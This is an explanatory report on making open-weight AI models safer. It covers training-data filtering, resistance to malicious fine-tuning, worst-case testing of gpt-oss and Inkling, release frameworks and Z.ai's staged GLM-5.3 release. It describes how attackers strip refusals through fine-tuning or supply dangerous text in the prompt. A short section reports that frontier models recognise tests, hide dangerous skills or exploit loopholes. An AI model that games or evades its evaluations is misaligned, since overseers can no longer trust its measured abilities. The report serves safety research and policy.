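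In the experiments, the researchers often used only the imprecise first stage. For the main part of pretraining, they deleted every document the word search flagged, or 8.4 percent of the total. They used the classifier in one version of the final phase, where it reduced the share of deleted documents from 9.4 to 5 percent. The filter therefore deleted a good deal of harmless biology text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Someone who could make a biological weapon would probably know the answers, though the questions themselves are not dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore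 left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model does not see the choices side by side.

On the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

The filtered models also withstood far more tampering than earlier defences had. The researchers fine-tuned them on the kind of biology papers that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models remained resistant for more than ten times as long as those with the best defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attacks on models protected by circuit breaking:

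| What the testers did | Model trained on filtered data | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on hazardous biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much earlier |
| Fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia articles | No change | Protection soon failed |
| Put example questions and answers in the prompt | Partly resisted | Resisted better |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answered correctly | Resisted |
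| Fine-tuned it and supplied the passage | Answered correctly | Answered correctly |

The second row matters most for everyday use. A business can adapt a filtered model to its own work without accidentally restoring the missing knowledge, because ordinary documents do not contain it.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information if someone supplies it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well once they had the summary. This matters because people increasingly connect models to search engines, which can fetch the documents that the filter removed.

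O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little in such cases, because a person with the same search engine could find and read the paper. That is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for and how the pieces fit together. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model with no background in virology would be a poor research assistant even with full internet access. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

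Circuit breaking fills part of the gap by making it harder for a model to use dangerous text in the prompt. Models with both protections did better across the range of attacks than models with only one. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put dangerous text in the prompt.

### How much protection 10,000 steps buys

O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the attack needed few resources, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand more.

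They think the shortage of suitable text may be a greater obstacle than the cost of computing. Assembling the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless. Teaching a model real weapons work would require experts to find, check and organise information that is much harder to obtain. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown. If the obstacle is real, it mostly stops amateurs, because a state weapons programme already has the experts and documents, though it also has less need of the model. If one person overcomes the obstacle and shares the altered weights, others can use them without repeating the work.

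Size is another reason for caution. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on a model about 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Those models were also weak for their size because the researchers stopped training early to save computing power. A bigger model learns more from each document, so it may be able to learn dangerous material from the few documents that a filter misses. According to the forum post, no one has rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes with size. Fine-tuning a larger model takes more computing power per step but might take fewer steps.

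Casper and colleagues cite a finding that data filtering was ineffective for a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, which are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how.

Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and abusive text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Making a pathogen more dangerous requires precise facts found in few documents, so removing those documents removes the ability. Insulting someone requires no special facts, and a model that has never seen abuse may be worse at recognising and avoiding it. A developer who wants a polite model therefore still has to train it to be polite.

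### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than weapons biology. A model can write excellent software without knowing anything about biological viruses, but learning how software works also means learning much about how it fails. Casper and colleagues give attack and defence in cybersecurity as an example of abilities that may be too closely connected for filtering to separate.

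Moonshot AI tried removing security material from a leading model's training in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to Maier, the company saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily as it added more of this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

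For comparison, the company also tested a version trained without these cuts. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. To pass, it had to gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target within three attempts. The cuts lowered the score from 90.5 to 81 percent, while K3 scored 33.3 percent.

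The extra training therefore raised the score by about 57 points without the cuts and about 48 points with them, so removing the security material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks somewhat larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but a model that succeeds on about four out of five tasks is still useful to an attacker.

Maier concludes that hacking ability emerges from general training data and that removing security material has a limited effect, and the numbers fit that view. A model that has practised finding bugs, reading unfamiliar code and working through long technical problems has most of what it needs to write an attack. But the comparison does not prove that general programming produced all of the remaining gain, because the filter may have missed some security material. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so filtering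 could not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training, and nobody knows how that would affect hacking ability in a model of this size.

Moonshot's figures also cover only the model as released. An attacker could fine-tune it on security exercises, and would not face the shortage of training material that may slow someone working on a biological weapon. Security researchers routinely publish software flaws and demonstrations of how to exploit them, and a computer can check whether an attack works.

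Moonshot defends the release by saying that it does not want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. AISI later found that the model performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, from June, which suggests that the gap was small at best.

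One company's restraint also has limited effect when its rivals do not match it. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro slightly too weak could download V4.1-Flash instead. Even so, Moonshot's published comparison is more informative than a general assurance that a developer has filtered its data, because outsiders can see what the filter achieved. Other developers could publish the same two numbers.

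### Putting a dangerous skill in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams with good reasons to want it. Modular training, which researchers at Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have worked on, is meant to avoid that loss by directing what the model learns from dangerous material into a separate group of weights, called a module. The developer can then remove the module and keep the rest of the model.

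An open-weight developer could publish the main model and withhold the module, perhaps offering the complete version to approved laboratories through a monitored service. People who downloaded the public model would not have the weights that contain the withheld skill, so they would have to teach it to the model, as they would with a model trained on filtered data. The developer would also have to guard the module, since anyone who stole it could attach it to the public model.

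O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler way to get a similar result with a closed model. The developer would train the model on filtered data and let trusted users connect it to a restricted library. This relies on the model's ability to use documents in the prompt, which is a weakness when strangers control the model.

Modular training protects an open model only if the dangerous skill stays inside the module. Some of it may leak into the main weights, where fine-tuning could strengthen it. The results from K3.1 Pro suggest that leakage would be a bigger problem for hacking than for biology, because much of hacking depends on programming ability, which the main model has to keep. Scale is the other main uncertainty. A method that separates knowledge cleanly in a small research model may not do so in a model with trillions of weights, and training a model that large to test this is extremely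 expensive.

### Unsolved technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer, several of which concern training. One is that researchers have mostly tested safeguards against fine-tuning, although people change models in many other ways, such as cutting out parts of a model, merging it with another, compressing it, or using its answers to train a new one. Each of these methods can weaken safety, and nobody has systematically tested tamper-resistant models against them. Developers have also trained most defences against only a narrow range of attacks, so training against a wider range is an obvious next experiment.

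Tamper-resistant training could also begin earlier. Developers now add it to a finished model, after the dangerous knowledge has spread through the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest running it for much longer or during pretraining. They also propose comparing the internals of models that never learned a subject with those of models that have only learned to hide it. O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered and unfiltered models that suit this kind of comparison because they differ mainly in their training data.

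Developers could also teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who extracts its knowledge gets instructions that fail. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having another AI model rewrite biology papers with errors, then adding the altered papers to the training data. It worked no better than filtering alone, and the false papers often improved the model's scores on the hazardous-biology test. The researchers suspect that the papers familiarised the model with the subject and helped it guess. The model may also get related subjects wrong, which would be a serious fault if students or doctors rely on it.

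Filtering has practical problems at full scale. The internet contains hundreds of languages, and a list of English terms will miss dangerous documents in most of them. Images and video need separate filters. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a training run, and would then have to start again.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can combine information scattered across their training data and draw conclusions that no single document contains. Even a perfect filter would not prevent this. Experiments on small models like those in *Deep Ignorance* cannot show how often it happens with dangerous knowledge, or whether it becomes more common as models improve.

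## How can a developer tell whether weights are safe to release?

Anyone can modify an open-weight model after its release, so the developer has to judge it by what other people could turn it into. This calls for worst-case testing, in which the developer removes the model's refusals, trains it for a dangerous task as a capable attacker might, and measures what it can do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025, and the American company Thinking Machines did a narrower version for its Inkling models in 2026. Few other developers have reported anything similar, and there is no agreement on which results should stop a release.

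### What refusal scores miss

Many published safety scores describe the model as its developer ships it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when testers use common tricks to get around the refusals. The index helps a company choose a model for customer service, but it is little help in judging whether the weights are safe to publish. Researchers from Waterloo and the safety group FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the safeguards of every one, according to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

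Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference the safeguards make. Their "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimated dangerous ability by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues also used. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Both run from 0 to 1, and a knowledgeable model that refuses everything scores zero.

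Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose with size from about 55 to 85 percent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while those without safeguards answered up to 95 percent. Multiplying accuracy by 95 percent compliance gives a score of about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the largest model was no more dangerous than the smallest.

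The pattern comes from two families of models with fairly simple safeguards, and the measure is rough. The accuracy score is based on harmless questions, so a model that does worse on dangerous ones would be less of a threat than the formula suggests. The test also overstates the ability of small models, since 55 percent is not far above the 46 percent from always picking the longest answer. The real difference between small and large models may therefore be wider than the scores suggest.

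Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate this gap before they train a model, because the model's size and the effort spent on safety training both affect the gap and are hard to change later.

### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a published one. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods.

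The researchers produced one version that almost never refused, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up its own improvement. The researchers left it out because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

They compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. For hacking, o3 was the only comparison. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests.

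| Test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with open models | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | No clear difference | Worse |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Clearly better | Worse |
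| SecureBio's four tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | About level |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not compared | Worse |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not compared | Both failed all five without hints |

Tuning mattered on the long-answer test because the ordinary version of gpt-oss refused to answer and scored zero. The tuned version beat the expert score of about 20 percent. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

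Tuning added little to the model's hacking ability. The ordinary version had never refused the hacking tasks, so tuning had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded code could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

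These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. The company rates a model "High" risk in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, and the tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability available from open models.

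### How the choice of comparison affects the result

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with the other models as published or with their refusals bypassed. This exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added. Because gpt-oss still had only a small lead, the finding of low marginal risk is fairly convincing for biology.

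The comparison with o3, by contrast, may understate what an open release gives an attacker. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not get. Wallace and colleagues treated its performance as the most that someone could extract from the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Tricking a monitored service is probably harder than running a private copy of an open model, so an attacker could gain from the release even if the open model is no better than o3.

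The tests could also have underestimated the model's potential. The training data for the tuned versions were limited, and the agent software was basic. The researchers did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which changes to a model a worst-case test should include, and that simple changes can sometimes raise ability well above what a developer advertises. Attackers can also use methods invented after the tests, because they can keep modifying the same weights for years.

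The hacking results are also out of date. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into even the easy simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in a different test network. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

### Inkling's outside testers

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, describes how the company assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models that accept text, images and sound. The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, more ordinary misuse, and harmful requests paired with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages. These pairs show whether a model recognises actual danger or just reacts to suspicious words.

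Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on misuse. Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested the model's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

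Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The altered models remained comparable to existing open ones. The company concluded that publishing the weights was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what open models already posed. It acknowledged that a model could add risk without being the most capable, for example by being easier to customise, and said it had considered this.

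The Inkling study used more outside testers than the gpt-oss study, but it simulated a weaker attacker. The altered Inkling models were trained only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at dangerous tasks. This difference probably matters more in hacking than in biology. Most of the improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores came from removing refusals and training it to search the web, so testing a model that merely complies may reveal much of the danger. In hacking, OpenAI got only a small gain from having gpt-oss practice, but further training can add much more, as it did when Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro with far more computing power than most attackers have.

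Thinking Machines announced its conclusions without the underlying scores, so readers cannot tell how close Inkling came to the strongest open models. The conclusions also depended on the company's argument that models at least as strong were already available for download. That argument becomes easier to make whenever another developer publishes a more dangerous model.

An assessment also applies only to the models tested. The July results, for example, do not apply to Inkling 2 Mini, a newer model used in the November benchmark study *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026). Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any important change to a model's training, design, tools or method of release.

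### How many developers test this way

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that most testing practices suit closed models and overlook the particular risks of open ones, and it proposes "proportional evaluation" to address those risks. Only one of the families met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none.

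That is strong evidence of poor testing, but not of dangerous models. A small model far behind the best ones might be safe to publish without elaborate tests. But if developers do not check, it may be impossible to tell the harmless models from the dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues also warn that the lack of common methods gives developers an incentive to add superficial safeguards that perform well on whichever test they choose.

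Cost is a reasonable objection to testing every model as thoroughly as gpt-oss. A university group cannot spend a million dollars imitating an attacker, and even a rich company cannot try every combination of training data and settings. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) addresses this problem using "proportionality" in a legal sense. Under this approach, a regulator should require a test only if it is informative enough to be worthwhile, and should choose the least burdensome test when several are equally effective. Regulators could do this only if the researchers who design tests documented how effective and burdensome each one is compared with the alternatives.

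Tse and colleagues suggest basing the level of safety checks on how a model's ability compares with that of the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model at the same level would need standard tests, and one well below it could go through a simpler process. This would spare most small developers the heavier requirements. But developers would still have to estimate the model's ability after tuning, since a weak score before that tuning could wrongly qualify it for the simpler process.

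### Four factors and three zones

Test results do not decide whether a developer should publish a model. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai combines four factors:

- **Deployment environment** is where people will use the model and under what controls. An open model may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated personal project.
- **Threat source** is who or what might cause harm, including accidents. Deliberate attackers range from ordinary users who copy published tricks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.
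- **Enabling capability** is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than the society can absorb. The framework has no units or formula for this comparison and relies on an overall judgement, though it sets a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones.

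Because the framework includes resilience, the same model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once defenders have prepared. The framework leaves open whose resilience counts. Published weights reach every country at once, including those with few security specialists. A developer that considers only well-defended countries will underestimate the danger to the rest.

Amateurs can use the altered copies of a model that professional teams publish, so a developer cannot dismiss a risk just because removing the safeguards is difficult.

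The developer then assigns the model to one of three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restricts or staggers access, for example to approved researchers or through an API |
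| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in a field such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because publishing the weights removes the monitoring and filters that could control a moderate risk. The framework therefore offers intermediate kinds of release, such as the limited access that Z.ai first gave security partners for GLM-5.3. If a developer discovers only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosting sites and defenders to limit the damage.

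The green zone standard is hard to meet because it covers altered copies of a model as well as the original. A developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that society can cope with that ability, or that the release adds little to what people already have. Showing that the model refuses dangerous requests is not enough.

### Making openness depend on evidence of safety

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, put more of the burden of proof on the developer. Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, they argue that a developer should open a model only when credible evidence shows that it can manage the risks. They propose several levels of access:

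- Most models could remain open to everyone.
- For a riskier model with clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data.
- In a sandbox, people could experiment with the model without getting the weights.
- If no form of access were safe enough, the developer would withhold the model.

These levels have no numerical scores. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biology. They recommend the "safety case", a structured argument in which the developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each one with evidence. A developer might claim that a fine-tuned copy cannot help a novice past a particular obstacle in making a weapon. Reviewers could challenge that claim and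 the tests behind it more easily than a general assurance that the model is safe.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that a wrongly delayed model can still be released later, whereas a wrong release is permanent. The main objection is that nobody can prove that a capable model will stay safe through every future change. Applied strictly, the rule could block the release of every advanced model, including many that would do little harm and much good. The rule also gives less guidance for cases where an equally dangerous model is already public and withholding another would deprive researchers of a useful tool while barely hindering criminals.

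If approved researchers can download the weights, a single leak turns the restricted release into an open one. Sandboxes avoid this because the weights stay with the provider, but they prevent some of the research that makes open weights valuable.

### An example with invented scores

An example with invented scores shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a developer tests models on a set of dangerous tasks, with a maximum score of 100:

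| Model tested | Invented score |
|---|---|
| The new model as shipped | 12 |
| The new model after worst-case tuning | 58 |
| The best existing open model, with refusals removed | 50 |
| The same open model after worst-case tuning | 55 |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards off | 74 |

The new model's score of 12 mostly reflects its refusals, so it is weak evidence that the model is harmless. The score of 58 is a better estimate of what an attacker could get from it.

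To find the marginal risk, the developer should compare models that have had the same treatment. The new model then scores 58 − 55 = 3 points more than the best existing open model. If the developer had tuned only its own model, the difference would have been 58 − 50 = 8 points, and the release would have looked more dangerous than it was.

The new model also scores 16 points below the best closed model, but attackers normally can't use the closed model with its safeguards off. If attackers who jailbreak the public version can get only 40 points' worth of help, the new open model would give them 18 points more than the closed service does, but only 3 more than the existing open model.

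Measurement error makes the decision harder, because if each score could be off by 4 points in either direction, the 3-point increase might reflect no real change or a considerably larger one. An average can also hide a decisive change. Tse and colleagues tell developers to look for "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that determine whether an attack is possible. A 3-point increase spread over many easy tasks might make little difference, but the same increase could mean that the model has learned the one step an amateur could not do.

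### How small increases add up

Suppose several companies publish models one after another. Each company tunes its own model and the best existing open model in the same way, and the closed models improve too. The scores are again invented. The best open model at the start scores 55.

| Release | Worst-case score | Gain over the previous best open model | Points behind the best closed model | Gain since the start |
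|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 62 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 65 | 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 69 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 73 | 4 | 16 | 18 |

Suppose companies release five open models in turn, all following the rule that a new model may score no more than 5 points above the best existing open model. The five also pass a rule that open models must stay at least 15 points behind the best closed one, because the closed models improve just as quickly. Yet together the releases raise the ability available to everyone by 18 points. If experts had judged that a model scoring 70 would give an amateur serious help with an attack, the fifth release would have crossed that threshold by adding only 4 points.

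Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about gpt-oss, advising developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change should alter their thresholds. In the example, a rule requiring a wider review once the total gain exceeded 10 points would have applied to the fourth release, before any model reached 70.

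Such a rule should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban, because defenders may have improved during the same period. If better security raised the danger line from 70 to 75, the fifth model would fall below it. Weaker defences could lower the line. A government institute that tests many developers' models with the same methods is better placed than any one company to keep the running total.

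### The lack of agreed limits

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Thinking Machines did not specify what evidence should allow or prevent a model's move to wider access, but promised a more detailed framework. OpenAI's definition of "High" risk depends on words such as "meaningful", which reviewers could reasonably interpret differently.

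Numerical limits are hard to set because test scores do not directly measure harm. Wallace and colleagues say that poor results in simulated networks are strong evidence that a model lacks skills needed for independent attacks, but that good results do not prove it has reached the "High" level. A numerical limit may therefore work best as a trigger for further review. A low score after thorough tuning could support a release, while a high one would require experts to examine the model's abilities more closely.

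Experts may still disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that making such a weapon with the AI of the time still took considerable biological expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and treated general-purpose models as a possible future concern. RAND studied the general-purpose models and was much more alarmed, so a threshold would depend heavily on which group set it.

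Even without agreed limits, a developer can make its judgement more credible by publishing its decision rule before testing begins, including the result that would make it delay the release. Outsiders might still think the rule too lax, but they could see whether the developer had changed it to suit the results.

### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each decided for themselves whether their models were safe enough to release. Both had a commercial interest in releasing them, and both chose the tests and comparisons. Their methods can still be sound, and OpenAI twice delayed gpt-oss before publishing it. Özcan and colleagues welcomed the delay announced in July 2025, which OpenAI attributed to safety concerns, but noted that the company had made the decision through a voluntary internal process without outside oversight.

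Leaving the decision to each company also produces inconsistent results. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk in areas such as biological weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, an open model, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks but had few restrictions. Anthropic thus took strict precautions and DeepSeek took almost none, though their models had similar general ability. General benchmarks do not measure the ability to help with weapons, so this comparison does not show that R1 was more dangerous. Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

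Outside testers reduce the conflict of interest, but the developer usually chooses them, decides how much access they get and summarises what they found. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, because attackers will have it too. Auditors would be more independent if they could publish their own results. A law requiring outside testing would stop developers from skipping it, but would also bring costs and disputes.

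### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Results can therefore understate a model's dangerous skills if it avoids showing them, or overstate them if it cheats. OpenAI guarded against cheating in its hacking tests by blocking websites that contained solutions, and its researchers saw none.

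Worst-case tuning may reduce the risk that a dangerous skill stays hidden, because it rewards the model for performing well on the relevant task. This works only if the tuning covers that skill and the model responds to the training. Training a model only to stop refusing gives less protection, since the model can comply and still do the work badly.

Apollo Research's tests of Inkling checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested, but most safety scores come without such a check. Developers could use more realistic tasks and compare a model's behaviour in obvious and disguised tests. Researchers with the weights can look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal signals. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers disclose whether their safety monitoring covers a model's full written reasoning or only its final answer, because the reasoning might contain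 a harmful plan even when the answer looks acceptable.

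## Does releasing in stages help?

A developer can widen access to a model step by step instead of publishing the weights straight away. While the weights stay private, the developer can still withdraw the model if people find problems that the developer's tests missed. Defenders also get time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool. The main test of this idea so far is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company held back for about two weeks in August 2026. Two weeks is enough to test safeguards and fix a few urgent flaws, but far from enough to repair the thousands that Z.ai and its partners had reported.

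### The stages of access

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages, starting with a small group of defenders and possibly ending with public weights. It has not yet set conditions for stopping, but the purpose of each stage suggests some.

| Stage | What the developer and others can learn | What could reasonably stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders use the model through the developer's service | Which software is vulnerable and what attackers may soon be able to do | Serious flaws in widely used software remain unrepaired |
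| Vetted users fine-tune it on the developer's servers | How much further training improves defensive tools, and how much it adds to dangerous skills | A little training makes the model much more dangerous |
| Vetted safety researchers study its weights and internal signals | How easily the safeguards come off and what the model can do without them | The unprotected model crosses a danger threshold |
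| The public uses a monitored service | How people try to misuse the model | Monitoring is preventing serious harm that would go ahead without it |
| Anyone downloads the weights | How people use and change the model without supervision | Nothing, because the release is permanent |

In the second stage, customers train the model on their own data, but the weights never leave the provider's machines, so the provider keeps the same controls as in a closed service. Thinking Machines, which runs such a service called Tinker, has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. But fine-tuning has defensive uses. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

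The third stage gives researchers access they otherwise get only from open models. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discovery that refusals can depend on a single pattern in a model's internal signals, which anyone with the weights can remove.

Each stage gives more people who might misuse the model access to it. But if the stages move too slowly, defenders may end up preparing for a model that newer ones have already overtaken. Thinking Machines therefore wants the stages to move quickly, but only when the evidence supports the next one, and it accepts that some models may never reach the last. If every model were certain to reach the last stage, staging would only delay the release. A developer who has promised the weights by a certain date can still learn from the earlier stages, but will find it awkward to act on any problems they reveal.

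### The GLM-5.3 release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it made by giving the base model of GLM-5.2 more post-training. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), hacking ability grew "faster than we expected" during this training. Axios reported that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, so the growth was at least partly deliberate.

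Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would release the model publicly in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of open weights.

Z.ai's own figures show why it was cautious:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
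|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws in real programs | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into attacks | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack-building tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: the same tasks in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

The IT company noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers an already known flaw, though news reports often described it as a test of finding flaws. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on this test, but Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, was only 4.5 points behind. The larger change was in building attacks, where GLM-5.3 scored far above K3 but still well below Mythos 5. For those two weeks, the delay kept people from using that new ability privately and without monitoring.

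SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the day it was announced. Selected security partners had access in controlled settings, and Z.ai said that only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. Z.ai thus ran the defenders' stage and the monitored public stage at the same time. Defenders had a head start on the weights, but little or none on the ordinary service.

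The weights appeared on 28 August, and compressed copies were available the same day, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article for IT professionals. A later article by noze dates the weights' release to 25 August, three days earlier than planned, so the delay lasted between 11 and 14 days. The model has since been downloaded more than 410,000 times in a single month, according to its model card.

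### Two weeks to repair 2,436 flaws

With the announcement, Z.ai opened a public register of security flaws that its GLM models had helped to find. On 18 August, the register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 rated high or critical, noze reported. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders keep the details secret while the software's maintainers prepare a fix.

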